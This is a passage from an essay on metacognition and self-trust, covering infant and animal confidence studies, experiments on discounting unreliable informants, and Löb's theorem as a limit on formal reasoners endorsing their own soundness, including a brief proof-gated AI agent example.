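The infants also probably didn't learn during the experiment which trials to avoid. Each had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they didn't ask for help more often as the session went on. Goupil and colleagues also considered whether infants automatically turn to a parent when nothing comes to mind. Fifteen infants in the group without the option of asking for help sometimes turned round, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones, which shows that infants don't do this untaught. But the infants in the other group had been taught to turn to a parent, and may have learned to do so whenever no answer came to mind.

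Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and they did no better than the group that could not ask. They may have felt sure of every answer. They also tended to know fewer words, though the difference was not statistically significant, so some may not have understood that they could ask. Infants may seek information selectively even earlier. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, found that 12-month-olds looked to the better-informed of the adults present, and only when they needed information.

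### Preschoolers and their confidence

On a three-point scale with pictures, children aged three to five reported more confidence when they correctly remembered whether they had seen an image than when they were wrong. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (Baer, Malik and Odic, 2021) cites a similar result for preschoolers identifying blurry, pixelated objects. Psychologists used to think that children under about four had little idea of what they knew. *Learning with certainty in childhood* (Baer and Kidd) mentions studies in which children who had just learned a fact said that they had always known it, though this may be partly because they had trouble with words such as "know".

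Young children also tend to be overconfident, which makes their ratings hard to interpret. A child who picks the most confident face after every answer might still feel surer of some answers than of others. Baer and colleagues therefore ask children which of two questions they are surer of answering correctly, so that a child can't give both the top rating.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment by Paulus and colleagues that compares children's reported confidence with where they look. Children aged about three and a half learned which objects went with which animals. They then picked the object for each animal from four options and rated their confidence on a row of five faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when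 they had answered correctly. In another experiment, by Balcomb and Gerken, children of the same age could skip questions about pairs they had learned. When they later had to answer every question, they did worse on the ones they had skipped.

These children seem to have a signal of how well they are doing before they can reliably report it. Their reports might be poor because the signal is not yet available to whatever produces a deliberate judgment, or because they have the feeling but don't know how to put it on a scale. A study by Lyons and Ghetti gives some support to the second explanation. They taught children aged three to five how to describe feelings of uncertainty, then found that what the children said matched which questions they skipped.

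### Feelings about thinking or estimates of risk?

Proust and the philosopher Peter Carruthers both accept that monkeys sensibly decline tests they would probably fail. They disagree about whether a monkey that does so is evaluating its own thinking.

Proust thinks that a monkey can monitor its own cognition even though it has no concept of memory and can't think of itself as having forgotten. She calls this ability *procedural metacognition*. On her account, when a monkey tries to remember a picture, the attempt has features that tend to go with success or failure, such as how quickly something comes to mind and how many alternatives come with it. An unconscious process compares these features with those of past attempts and produces an *epistemic feeling*, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty. This feeling makes the monkey more or less willing to take a test on the picture.

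Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, use the word more strictly. They call a state metacognitive only if it represents some of the creature's own mental states. Controlling or responding to those states isn't enough. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult choice imagines what will follow from each option. It expects the wrong key to bring a boring wait with no food, so the key for skipping the trial seems better. Its attitude is about what will happen to it, and they call this an appraisal of risk.

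They explain Hampton's results in a similar way. If a monkey still has the picture in mind, taking the test looks promising, and if it doesn't, the guaranteed food looks better. The monkey needs a memory of the picture to succeed, but it doesn't need to think about whether it has one. According to Carruthers, a monkey that looks through the tubes is curious about where the food is, which is a question about the world. The monkey's ignorance triggers this curiosity but isn't what the curiosity is about.

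One argument for this account comes from capuchins, which at first rarely skipped trials when given the option. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that the monkeys might just be less sensitive to risk. A capuchin that guesses gets food half the time with two possible answers, but only about 17% of the time with six. If skipping a trial is worth, say, 30% of a reward, guessing is better with two answers and worse with six. When researchers later gave capuchins a test with six answers, the monkeys began to skip difficult trials.

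Carruthers and Williams also cite a study in which Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults two tasks. One was modelled on the monkeys' tests, and the other required participants to say how confident they were. Autistic participants did as well as the others on the first task but worse on the second. Scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated, and only scores on the second were related to skill at working out what other people are thinking.

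The near-zero correlation counts against the idea that monkeys skip a trial by doing what people do when they report their confidence. It counts less clearly against Proust, because she also thinks the two abilities are separate and expects to find one without the other. But she holds that people use their epistemic feelings when they make explicit judgments about themselves. If so, people with more accurate feelings should give somewhat more accurate reports, and the result is hard for her to explain unless the tasks measured the two abilities poorly.

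Proust relies partly on a rat experiment by Kepecs and Mainen. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours, chose according to which was stronger, and waited several seconds for a possible reward. It could give up waiting and start again. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats were more willing to wait after a right choice than after a wrong one, so they couldn't have been relying on the mixture alone. About 20% of the neurons recorded in one area at the front of the brain predicted whether the choice was right. Proust argues that these neurons tracked accuracy rather than expected reward.

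Carruthers can give a fairly good reply. The same mixture may smell slightly different to a rat each time. If one odour seems clearly stronger, the rat is both more likely to choose correctly and more likely to expect food. Its willingness to wait would then depend on its impression of the odours, with no need for a further state that evaluates this impression. He and Williams say something similar about chimpanzees that went to collect their food before being told whether they had answered correctly. To do this, a chimpanzee only needs to judge that the picture it touched was the one on the screen earlier.

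### What would decide between them

In most of these experiments, a right answer earns food. An animal that expects to be right therefore expects to be fed, and will usually behave the same way whichever expectation guides it. Experimenters could separate the two by showing a coloured light on trials where only a *wrong* answer earns food. Once an animal had learned what the light meant, a signal of expected food should reverse on those trials, while a signal of accuracy should not. If the animal could also use the accuracy signal in a new way, for example to choose which pictures to look at again, Proust's account would be hard to reject. If every signal that guided its behaviour reversed with the reward, Carruthers's account would be more plausible.

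Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment to test whether people need metacognition to realise that they lack information. Participants would look for information while doing a second task. For some, this task would involve rating their own confidence. For others, it would be equally hard but have nothing to do with their own minds. If people do need metacognition, the confidence ratings should interfere more with the search for information. Carruthers and Williams predict that both tasks will interfere equally.

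A result with monkeys shows why the control task matters. Smith and colleagues found that doing a second task at the same time impaired monkeys' use of the skip option more than their answers. Hampton takes this to show that deciding whether to answer is largely distinct from answering. But weighing risks may also take attention, so the result doesn't show that the monkeys were monitoring their own thinking.

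Experiments would not settle all of the disagreement. Suppose researchers find a signal that tracks a monkey's accuracy whatever the reward is. On a theory like Shea's, the signal represents how reliable the monkey's memory is on this occasion. Carruthers could answer that the state of the memory causes the signal without the signal being about it, just as the feeling of hunger need not be about the stomach. Proust thinks a more detailed version of Carruthers's theory of curiosity might be very close to her own. Neither theory implies that the monkey has an opinion about its memory in general.

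### What the signal is good for

A creature can use the signal to weigh its chance of being right against what it would lose by being wrong. Suppose one of Hampton's monkeys values the guaranteed food 60% as much as its favourite. It should take the test only when its chance of being right is above 60%. To do this, it must tell stronger memories from weaker ones and set the right threshold for taking the test. Baer and Kidd report that children improve at both as they get older. They notice smaller differences in how sure they are, and they become less overconfident.

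A creature can also use the same signal to decide when to stop looking. Hampton notes that monkeys stop a search that takes effort once they have enough information, and according to Tanesini, human inquirers also need a signal for when to stop. A child can use the signal in learning, by asking about a word she feels unsure of and moving on from one she feels sure of.

A high or low signal carries little information about why an answer is likely to be right or wrong. It can also be wrong with no indication that it is. Researchers found that monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than about low-contrast ones, although they were no more accurate on them. People learning a new concept can become too confident after a run of lucky guesses, and Baer and Kidd point out that these learners may then stop collecting the information that would have corrected them.

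Proust says that animals also learn over time how likely they are to succeed at a type of task, and adjust how readily they attempt it. This is closer to a view of a faculty than a signal about a single answer is, but the animal may still treat each type of task separately. In studies that Baer and Kidd review, children aged four to seven who were good at judging how sure they were about numbers were also good at it for areas, but not necessarily for emotions on faces. These abilities went together more consistently in children aged six to nine. An animal could judge its chances well on every task without recognising that several of the tasks depended on its memory, and it would need to recognise this before it could conclude that its memory was poor.

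The pilot who may lack oxygen needs this more general kind of judgment. Her feeling of confidence gives her no warning, and she can treat the altimeter reading as a warning only because she knows that she has a capacity for judgment and that altitude can impair it.

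## Can children and animals discount an unreliable source?

The pilot who may lack oxygen doubts her calculation because of what she knows about altitude. A more common skill is learning that a particular person or clue tends to mislead, and then paying less attention to it. Psychologists have looked for this kind of source assessment in small children, dogs, pigs and chimpanzees.

Philosophers are interested in these experiments because responding to an undermining defeater, a reason to distrust the evidence for a belief, seems to require thinking about that evidence. A girl who sees a toy go into a red box, then opens the box and finds it empty, can replace her belief with its opposite without thinking about why she held it. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) describes a different case, in which a visitor asks a stranger the way to the post office and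 sets off, and a traffic warden then warns her that the stranger is a pathological liar. The warning doesn't tell her where the post office is. To use it, she apparently has to pick out the stranger's directions as her evidence and judge that they are probably misleading. If a two-year-old or a dog can do this, it can assess its evidence without being able to explain why it believes anything.

### A different kind of mind?

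Some philosophers think that a creature isn't rational unless it can ask whether its reasons are good. Melis and Blakey find versions of this view in the work of Matthew Boyle, Christine Korsgaard and John McDowell. Boyle describes rational animals as those that can adjust their beliefs by reflecting critically on their own assessments of reasons. Korsgaard holds that a reflective mind can't settle for perception and desire, and needs a reason. McDowell thinks that people are obliged to reflect on whether the connections they treat as rational really are rational. These philosophers can accept that people often form beliefs without reflecting. A woman who sees rain and believes that it is raining hasn't weighed any reasons, but she can say why she believes it if asked.

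On this view, reflection changes the rest of the mind, so even an adult's quickest beliefs differ in kind from a dog's. McDowell, for instance, argued that perception involves concepts only in reflective people. Dogs and toddlers may behave intelligently, but they can't appreciate why a belief is the right one to hold, so they are rational only in a loose sense.

Melis and Blakey think the difference is one of degree, because a child could learn to assess evidence using abilities she already has. Their example is a newcomer to an office getting to know a colleague called Sam.

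1. Sam says he will be at the meeting, and the newcomer believes him. He isn't there, so she gives up the belief.
2. The same thing happens when he promises to come to lunch and to send her a document.
3. She notices that all these mistaken beliefs came from Sam, and concludes that he is unreliable.
4. The next time Sam promises something, she suspends judgment.

To reach the conclusion in step 3, she needs only to be able to correct a belief she finds is false and to generalise from several cases. Small children can do both. In step 4, however, she treats what Sam says as evidence likely to mislead her, which is what reflection was supposed to be.

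One objection is that her conclusion is itself a thought about thoughts. Evidence is evidence for believing something, so nobody could fully understand that Sam is a bad source of evidence without the concept of belief. Melis and Blakey accept this, but reply that people acquire concepts gradually. A child can pick out several glasses, and say that the red one is taller than the blue one, before she can tell glasses from cups or knows that people drink from them. She might likewise group the things an unreliable person tells her, and treat them all as bad, before she understands that they are bad reasons for believing something.

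Someone could accept this account of how children develop and still say that it describes a creature without reason turning into one that has it. Melis and Blakey answer that a seven-year-old who later masters calculus is also transformed, in a sense, but nobody thinks she has acquired a new kind of mind. They also argue that opponents who don't regard mind and body as separate substances must identify a mechanism behind reflection that unreflective creatures lack. The newcomer doesn't seem to need such a mechanism. She concludes from an empty chair that Sam isn't at the meeting, then applies the same procedure to several conclusions of this sort and concludes that he is unreliable.

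This reply shows how reflection might develop without a new mechanism, but it doesn't show that there is no difference in kind. A mason builds an arch stone by stone, just as he builds a wall, yet the arch can't stand by itself until the last stone is in. Boyle could say that the parts of a mind similarly work differently once it can ask why it believes what it does.

Step 4 also raises a difficulty, because the newcomer could state what she has learned without mentioning evidence. She could say that when Sam promises to be somewhere, he often isn't. This is an ordinary fact about Sam, like the fact that the number 12 bus is often late. She might stop expecting him at lunch just as she would stop expecting the bus on time. Her behaviour would then look like a response to an undermining defeater, though she had never thought of his promises as evidence.

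### Who got the names right?

Preschoolers prefer people who have been right before. In a study that Melis and Blakey describe, Koenig and colleagues (2004) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults naming familiar objects. One adult was always right and the other was always wrong, for example mixing up a shoe and a ball. When an experimenter asked whether anyone had said something wrong, both age groups identified the inaccurate adult more often than chance. The adults then gave different names, such as "toma" and "mido", to something the children had never seen before. Children who had answered the questions about both adults correctly went with the accurate adult in 67% of these trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

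Other researchers have found similar results when they delayed or omitted the questions about who was wrong, when the adults were less consistently right or wrong, and when several days passed before the children heard the new names. Even eight-month-old infants prefer to follow the gaze of someone who has looked in the right places.

Tests of whether children discount an unreliable source usually involve the same kind of information throughout. If a child has heard a woman misname a shoe and a cup, the child may avoid her names only because the child associates her naming things with mistakes. An experimenter can test for this by having the woman point to a hiding place instead. A child who has concluded that the woman is unreliable should be wary the first time she points, whereas a child who has only linked her naming with mistakes should not.

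Kidd and colleagues ran a 2013 experiment in which an adult promised children aged three to five something attractive, such as new crayons, and either brought it or came back without it. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised another if the child didn't eat the first one while she was away. Children who had received what she promised waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three. The crayons were nothing like the marshmallow, so the disappointed children must have learned something about the woman or the situation. But each child met only one adult, either reliable or unreliable, so Melis and Blakey think a general bad feeling about her could also explain the result.

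### Two-year-olds, dogs and pigs

In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) gave each subject two informants to compare and also changed the context. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 pet dogs and 21 pigs, which searched for a toy or food behind one of two screens. Before each search, an informant did something at one of the screens. The reliable informant always indicated the right screen, and the unreliable one did so half the time. The informants wore different colours so the subjects could tell them apart.

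Both informants first crouched behind a screen. Later they knelt between the screens and lifted a container above one of them, and in the last stage a sound came from behind one of the screens. Learning what crouching signals doesn't help anyone interpret a sound. If a dog had learned only to ignore one woman's crouching, it should therefore have trusted her again when she started lifting containers. Continued distrust would fit a dog that had learned to distrust the woman herself. The unreliable informant misled the subjects on eight trials in all, including the first time she used each action.

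The children, dogs and pigs all treated the reliable and unreliable informants alike. They followed both less often as the actions changed, even on the first trial of each new action, and the decline was steepest in the children. Dogs followed the informants about 91% of the time on average and pigs about 58%. In further tasks the two informants appeared together, for example pointing at different bowls, and the subjects chose the reliable one almost exactly half the time. Of the 88 subjects that finished these tasks, four chose the reliable informant more than 80% of the time, and four others chose the unreliable one that often.

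Blakey and colleagues think the subjects may have decided that both informants were unreliable, or may have become less and less sure what to do. A child who had come to think that she was bad at the game would behave the same way. The later actions were also less eye-catching than crouching. The researchers doubt that this explains the decline, because dogs still followed the sound more than 75% of the time and two-year-olds, who usually follow people's cues better than animals do, declined the most. The dogs' responses show that they could use the sound, but not that they found it as good a cue as a person crouching behind a screen.

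The design also gave the subjects little reason to treat the informants differently. When an informant is right half the time, following her, choosing the opposite screen and guessing all succeed half the time. A dog that had worked out that she was unreliable could therefore keep following her and find just as much food. The pointing task is more informative because the bowl next to the reliable informant always contained a reward, while the other bowl contained one only half the time.

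Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, gave a tablet version of the task to 120 adults, all university students. When they chose the wrong screen, half saw a cross and then saw the reward appear above the other screen. The rest saw no reward. The researchers sorted participants by whether they came to follow the unreliable informant less than the reliable one.

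| Feedback | Followed the unreliable informant less | Followed both | Neither pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (60 adults) | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Weak (60 adults) | 5 | 47 | 8 |

Most adults with weak feedback kept following both informants, although adults can recognise an unreliable person. When the two informants then stood at different screens, only adults with strong feedback preferred the reliable one. Even the 28 who had followed both informants after strong feedback chose the reliable one in an average of 3.8 of six later trials, slightly but significantly more than the three expected from guessing. They may have known that the other informant was unreliable but seen no point in ignoring her until they had someone better to follow.

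These results make it hard to conclude much from the failure of the toddlers, dogs and pigs. A clear success would have been hard to interpret too. As the researchers acknowledge, subjects that preferred the reliable informant might have associated her with food, since following her brought more of it. Changing the action rules out an association with crouching, but not with the person. An experimenter could control for this by having the unreliable informant hand out treats between trials, so that the dogs linked her with more food than the other informant. A dog that happily ran up to her but ignored where she crouched would be discounting her as a source of information.

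Older children do somewhat better. In *Reflective belief revision before the age of reason*, Blakey, Dow and colleagues (2026) tested 93 children aged three to six with informants who were right all the time or half the time. Age and language skills predicted how far children followed the reliable informant over the unreliable one. Neither predicted whom they preferred when the informants competed in a new context. The researchers conclude that children may have a basic ability to reflect on their reasons before the age of about six, and that this ability may depend less on language than some philosophers assume. The second claim is less secure because language skills did predict how far children followed the reliable informant, though children with better language may also be more attentive or better at understanding what an experimenter wants.

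### Saying why

Children find it much harder to explain their choice of informant than to choose a good one. In one of three relevant studies that Melis and Blakey review, Butler and colleagues found that children of all ages from three to seven tended to pick a generally reliable informant over an unreliable one. Four- and five-year-olds could also pick out an informant who had checked her information, but six- and seven-year-olds were better at explaining this choice.

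Rohwer and colleagues asked children aged three to seven to justify correct claims about whether they knew something. Children under five adequately justified claims to know 23% of the time, and older children 85%. Children found it even harder to explain why they didn't know something. Those under six managed this 21% of the time, and six- and seven-year-olds 81%. Blakey and others asked children to explain how they had chosen the information they needed for a task.

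| Age | Gave a relevant explanation | Gave a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 50% | about 15% |
| 6 | about 60% | about 30% |
| 7 | 75–80% | about 50% |

Children can assess other people's reasons rather earlier. Schleihauf, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons*, found that four- and five-year-olds told good reasons from bad ones, while three-year-olds did not. In another of their experiments, with 80 children, four- and five-year-olds also took account of reasons *about* reasons. They were more likely to change their minds after hearing something that discredited their original reason than after hearing something that supported it. This is fairly good evidence that they responded to an undermining defeater, but these children understood verbal arguments, so it doesn't show what a child could do without language.

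Children can choose well before they can explain the choice, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that they become rational only when they can answer "Why do you believe that?" A four-year-old can already say which adult used the wrong word and reject the next word that adult offers. But Boyle could say that the child has begun to reflect and is still learning to talk about it, just as children who look at the right face on a confidence scale may not yet know how to report their confidence. He would then have to accept that people reflect earlier than many philosophers have supposed, but he could still deny that dogs reflect.

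### The stone in the box

The strongest evidence from animals comes from chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) carried out five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda. In each one, they hid food in a box and gave the chimpanzees clues about where it was. According to ScienceAlert, seeing a piece of apple through the clear side of a box was a strong clue, and hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was a weaker one.

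In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee received a clue about one box and chose, then received a clue about the other box and chose again. The researchers varied which clue came first. The order matters because different ways of choosing lead to different patterns of choices.

| Way of choosing | Strong clue, then weak | Weak clue, then strong |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first choice | Stays | Stays |
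| Always follow the latest clue | Switches | Switches |
| Go by the stronger clue | Stays | Switches |

The chimpanzees mostly followed the last pattern. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports results from two experiments of this design with 15 animals. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed less than once in a thousand times. Schleihauf and colleagues also found that a formal model of rational belief revision predicted the choices well. According to Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, this comparison helped rule out the idea that the animals just favoured the latest evidence.

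In the third experiment described in *The evolution of rationality*, researchers removed the box with the strongest evidence to see whether the chimpanzees had kept the weaker evidence in mind. In the fourth, they varied how much new evidence the chimpanzees received. The fifth is closest to the case of the visitor looking for the post office, because it tested how the chimpanzees responded when a clue turned out to be misleading.

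The conference abstract describes a matching experiment with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then pulled out a screen, which either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was transparent. In the other version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose the box it came from, and the experimenter took either a stone or a leaf out of it. A stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer much reason to expect an apple. A leaf couldn't have, so the rattle was as good a clue as before. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf.

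The leaf is an important control because it suggests that the chimpanzees connected the stone with the noise. If they had simply concluded that a box with something inedible in it contained no apple, the leaf should have put them off as much as the stone did, but it didn't.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Jan Engelmann, a co-author, told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Two outside researchers interviewed by the magazine were also impressed. Brian Hare thought the tasks were obviously easy for the animals. Christopher Krupenye agreed that chimpanzees reflect, but was agnostic about what their reflection contains, since they have no language and may think mainly in pictures.

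However, a good fit with a model of rational belief revision can't show that the chimpanzees evaluate their evidence. The model predicts which box a rational chooser would pick, and a chimpanzee could pick the same box because each clue strengthens or weakens its expectation of food there. Carruthers explains monkeys' decisions to decline tests in much the same way.

The stone looks harder to explain like this, but some arithmetic with invented numbers suggests that it isn't. Suppose a box has a 50% chance of containing an apple and, independently, a 10% chance of containing a stone, and that it rattles if it contains either. The probability that it rattles is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.55. So once it has rattled, the probability of an apple is

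0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91

If a stone then comes out, it fully explains the noise, and the probability of an apple drops back to 50%. Even a weak clue for the other box would then make that box the better choice. If a leaf comes out, the probability stays at 91%. The stone works as an undermining defeater should, but the calculation is only about apples, stones and noises. A chimpanzee that reasoned this way would need a good understanding of what makes boxes rattle, but it would not need to think about its evidence or beliefs.

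The calculation also weakens the claim that an undermining defeater shows whether a creature can reflect. Melis and Blakey can reply that they mean a particular kind of defeater, the discovery that a *source* is unreliable, whereas a stone discredits only one noise. But the newcomer could learn about Sam in the same way, as a fact about how often his promises come true. Blakey and colleagues recognise this general problem in their study of toddlers and animals. If reflection grows out of simpler responses to evidence, there will presumably always be a simpler explanation of what a creature does when it begins to reflect.

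### From other people to oneself

The chimpanzee that stopped trusting the rattle had no reason to doubt its hearing or sight, since there was a rattle, and there was something behind the glass that looked like an apple. The preschoolers who rejected what the inaccurate adult said had no reason to doubt themselves either. So a creature could be very good at discounting unreliable people and clues without ever doubting its own eyes or memory.

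A few studies come closer to showing self-doubt. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) gave apes and young children evidence that conflicted with what they already believed and was as strong as their original evidence. Both often looked for more information, starting where they had originally thought the reward was. If they had been thinking only about the new evidence, they would more likely have looked where it pointed. The researchers infer that the apes and children were re-examining the reasons for their earlier belief and recognised that it might be wrong. Apes were more sensitive to conflicting physical evidence, and children to a peer who disagreed with them.

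Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees trade their chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees were more likely to trade if they hadn't seen where the food went.

By age four or five, children can also recognise their own past mistakes. In the usual test, a child sees a sweet packet, says it contains sweets, finds something else inside, and then has to say what she first thought was in it. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) suggest that children may first learn from disagreements with their peers that they can be wrong. Melis and Blakey think dealing with such disagreement could also lead a child to the concept of belief, once she notices that other people, like her, get their information from their surroundings.

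In all these cases, though, the doubt concerns a single belief or guess. A child who remembers being wrong about the packet has no reason to think her eyes are faulty, because anybody would have expected sweets. To doubt a faculty by the newcomer's method, she would have to notice that several of her mistakes came from the same faculty. It is easy to tell that Sam's promises all come from him, but much harder to tell which mistakes come from memory. If a boy goes to get his toy car from the shelf and it isn't there, he may have misremembered where he put it, or his sister may have moved it. Even if he did misremember, he may not connect this mistake with forgetting the words of a song.

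Experimenters could test for this by changing the context, as Blakey and colleagues did with their informants. Children could first play a game in which they had to remember where animals were hiding, with delays long enough to cause plenty of mistakes. They would then play a different memory game, such as repeating a list of foods, and an equally difficult game that depended only on sight. In both new games, they could give up part of their prize to get the answer from a helper. A child who had learned only that the animal game was hard would ask for help no more often than other children in either new game. A child who had lost confidence in general would ask more often in both. A child who asked more often only in the new memory game, starting from the first trial, would be discounting her memory as the newcomer discounts Sam.

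## Can a formal reasoner endorse its own soundness?

Self-trust is easier to study in formal systems than in children. Nobody can inspect every step of a child's reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether she doubts her memory or just finds a game difficult. A formal system's rules determine exactly what counts as a step, so logicians can prove what the system can establish about itself. The main result is that a consistent system able to do ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, as a general principle, that whatever it proves is true. This result applies to reasoners whose conclusions are the theorems of such a system, and language models are not reasoners of this kind.

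### Writing self-trust down

A formal system has a language, some axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms state basic facts about whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is therefore perfect reliability. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems prove falsehoods.

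PA is only about numbers, but the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to use numbers as codes for sentences and proofs. A sentence about numbers can then state that a sentence φ has a proof in PA. Logicians write this sentence as □φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ, a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in PA's proofs, from PA ⊢ φ, which is our own statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ.

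A system T would have full self-trust if it proved the following for every sentence φ.

□φ → φ

The *soundness schema* is an infinite list of sentences of the form "if I prove φ, then φ", one for each φ. As *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) points out, a system cannot express the single claim that all its theorems are true unless it has an extra predicate for truth. The schema is the closest thing a proof system has to a belief that its own reasoning is reliable. With it, the system could infer φ from the fact that φ has a proof, without going through the proof.

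### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. The sentence stating that the system is consistent is ¬□(0 = 1). Since the system proves that 0 is not 1, this sentence is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. So Gödel had already shown that such a system cannot prove one sentence in the schema.

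Martin Löb extended the result to every sentence in 1955.

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The system can prove "if the system proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

Löb's proof uses three facts about provability in systems such as PA.

- *Necessitation:* if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof by calculation.
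- *Distribution:* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining the two proofs and adding one step gives a proof of ψ.
- *Introspection:* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is roughly necessitation carried out inside T.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose φ is "Opening the gate is safe". Gödel's coding provides a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In effect, ψ means "If this sentence is provable, opening the gate is safe."

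The steps below adapt the derivation in Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). If T proves □φ → φ, then it also proves each of these lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by introspection.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
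7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T proves □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. Without it, T can show that if ψ is provable then φ is provable, but it can't go on to infer φ.

If a system proved □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent system can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. Ahrenbach notes that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners *modest*, because they are confident in particular beliefs they have proofs for but have no general confidence in their beliefs.

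Sometimes a proof of the conditional is easier to find than a direct proof of φ. Levine gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the other player will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, PA proves that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate. This conditional has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. The proof of the conditional relies on how the programs work and doesn't assume that PA is sound in general.

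### What a system can still do

These theorems do not stop a system from using its rules. If PA has proved "if φ then ψ" and has proved φ, it can derive ψ without first proving that its rules are sound. Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows that if a system had to add each rule as a premise before using it, it would need endless premises and never reach ψ. A system can also be sound even though it can't prove that it is.

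Even if a formal system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be no more reassuring than Reid's suspect vouching for his own honesty. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent.

A system can also endorse its proofs one at a time. Write m:φ for the claim that the number m codes a proof of φ. For each particular number m, PA proves m:φ → φ, a fact that *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) traces to Gödel in 1938. If m codes a proof of φ, PA can prove φ, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA can prove that it doesn't, and the conditional holds trivially. But unless PA proves φ, it can't prove the general claim that φ holds if *any* number codes a proof of φ.

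In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can nevertheless prove its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert had in mind when he called for consistency proofs in the 1920s. Hilbert wanted to know that no actual finite derivation ends in a contradiction. Artemov represents this as an infinite series of claims, one for each possible derivation. He thinks Gödel's single sentence is stronger, because PA's axioms also allow interpretations with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms don't rule out that one of these extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no such number codes a real derivation.

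Artemov's method finds a limit on the complexity of the sentences in any given derivation. PA can define truth for sentences up to that limit, though not for all sentences at once. PA can then prove that every line of the derivation is true, so none of the lines is 0 = 1. PA also proves that this method works for every derivation.

One difficulty is that PA can prove the same of a worthless method. The method is to check whether a given derivation ends in 0 = 1. If it doesn't, PA can prove that by inspecting the derivation. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves anything, including that the derivation *doesn't* end in 0 = 1. Artemov discusses a method like this and excludes it because it corresponds to no genuine argument for consistency. He adds that Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgment, about which sentence expresses consistency. This reply is fair, but it means that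 much of the reassurance comes from the informal argument, which someone outside PA has to assess.

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) proves that PA cannot use Artemov's method to show the consistency of PA plus the sentence stating that PA is consistent. But *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) reports that the method works for some systems stronger than PA. Artemov emphasises that such proofs add no theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove any instance of the soundness schema that it could not prove before. He says that his result removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but how much it would help depends on what such a system needs to verify.

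### A machine that may act only on what it has proved

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may perform an act only after proving a particular sentence. Most of his examples come from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose the machine controls a reservoir gate and may open it only after proving A, "Opening the gate is safe". The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system the machine uses.

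1. The assistant proves A and tells the machine.
2. The machine knows how the assistant works, so it proves □A.
3. To open the gate, the machine must prove A.
4. It could get from □A to A if it had □A → A.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this conditional only if it can prove A.

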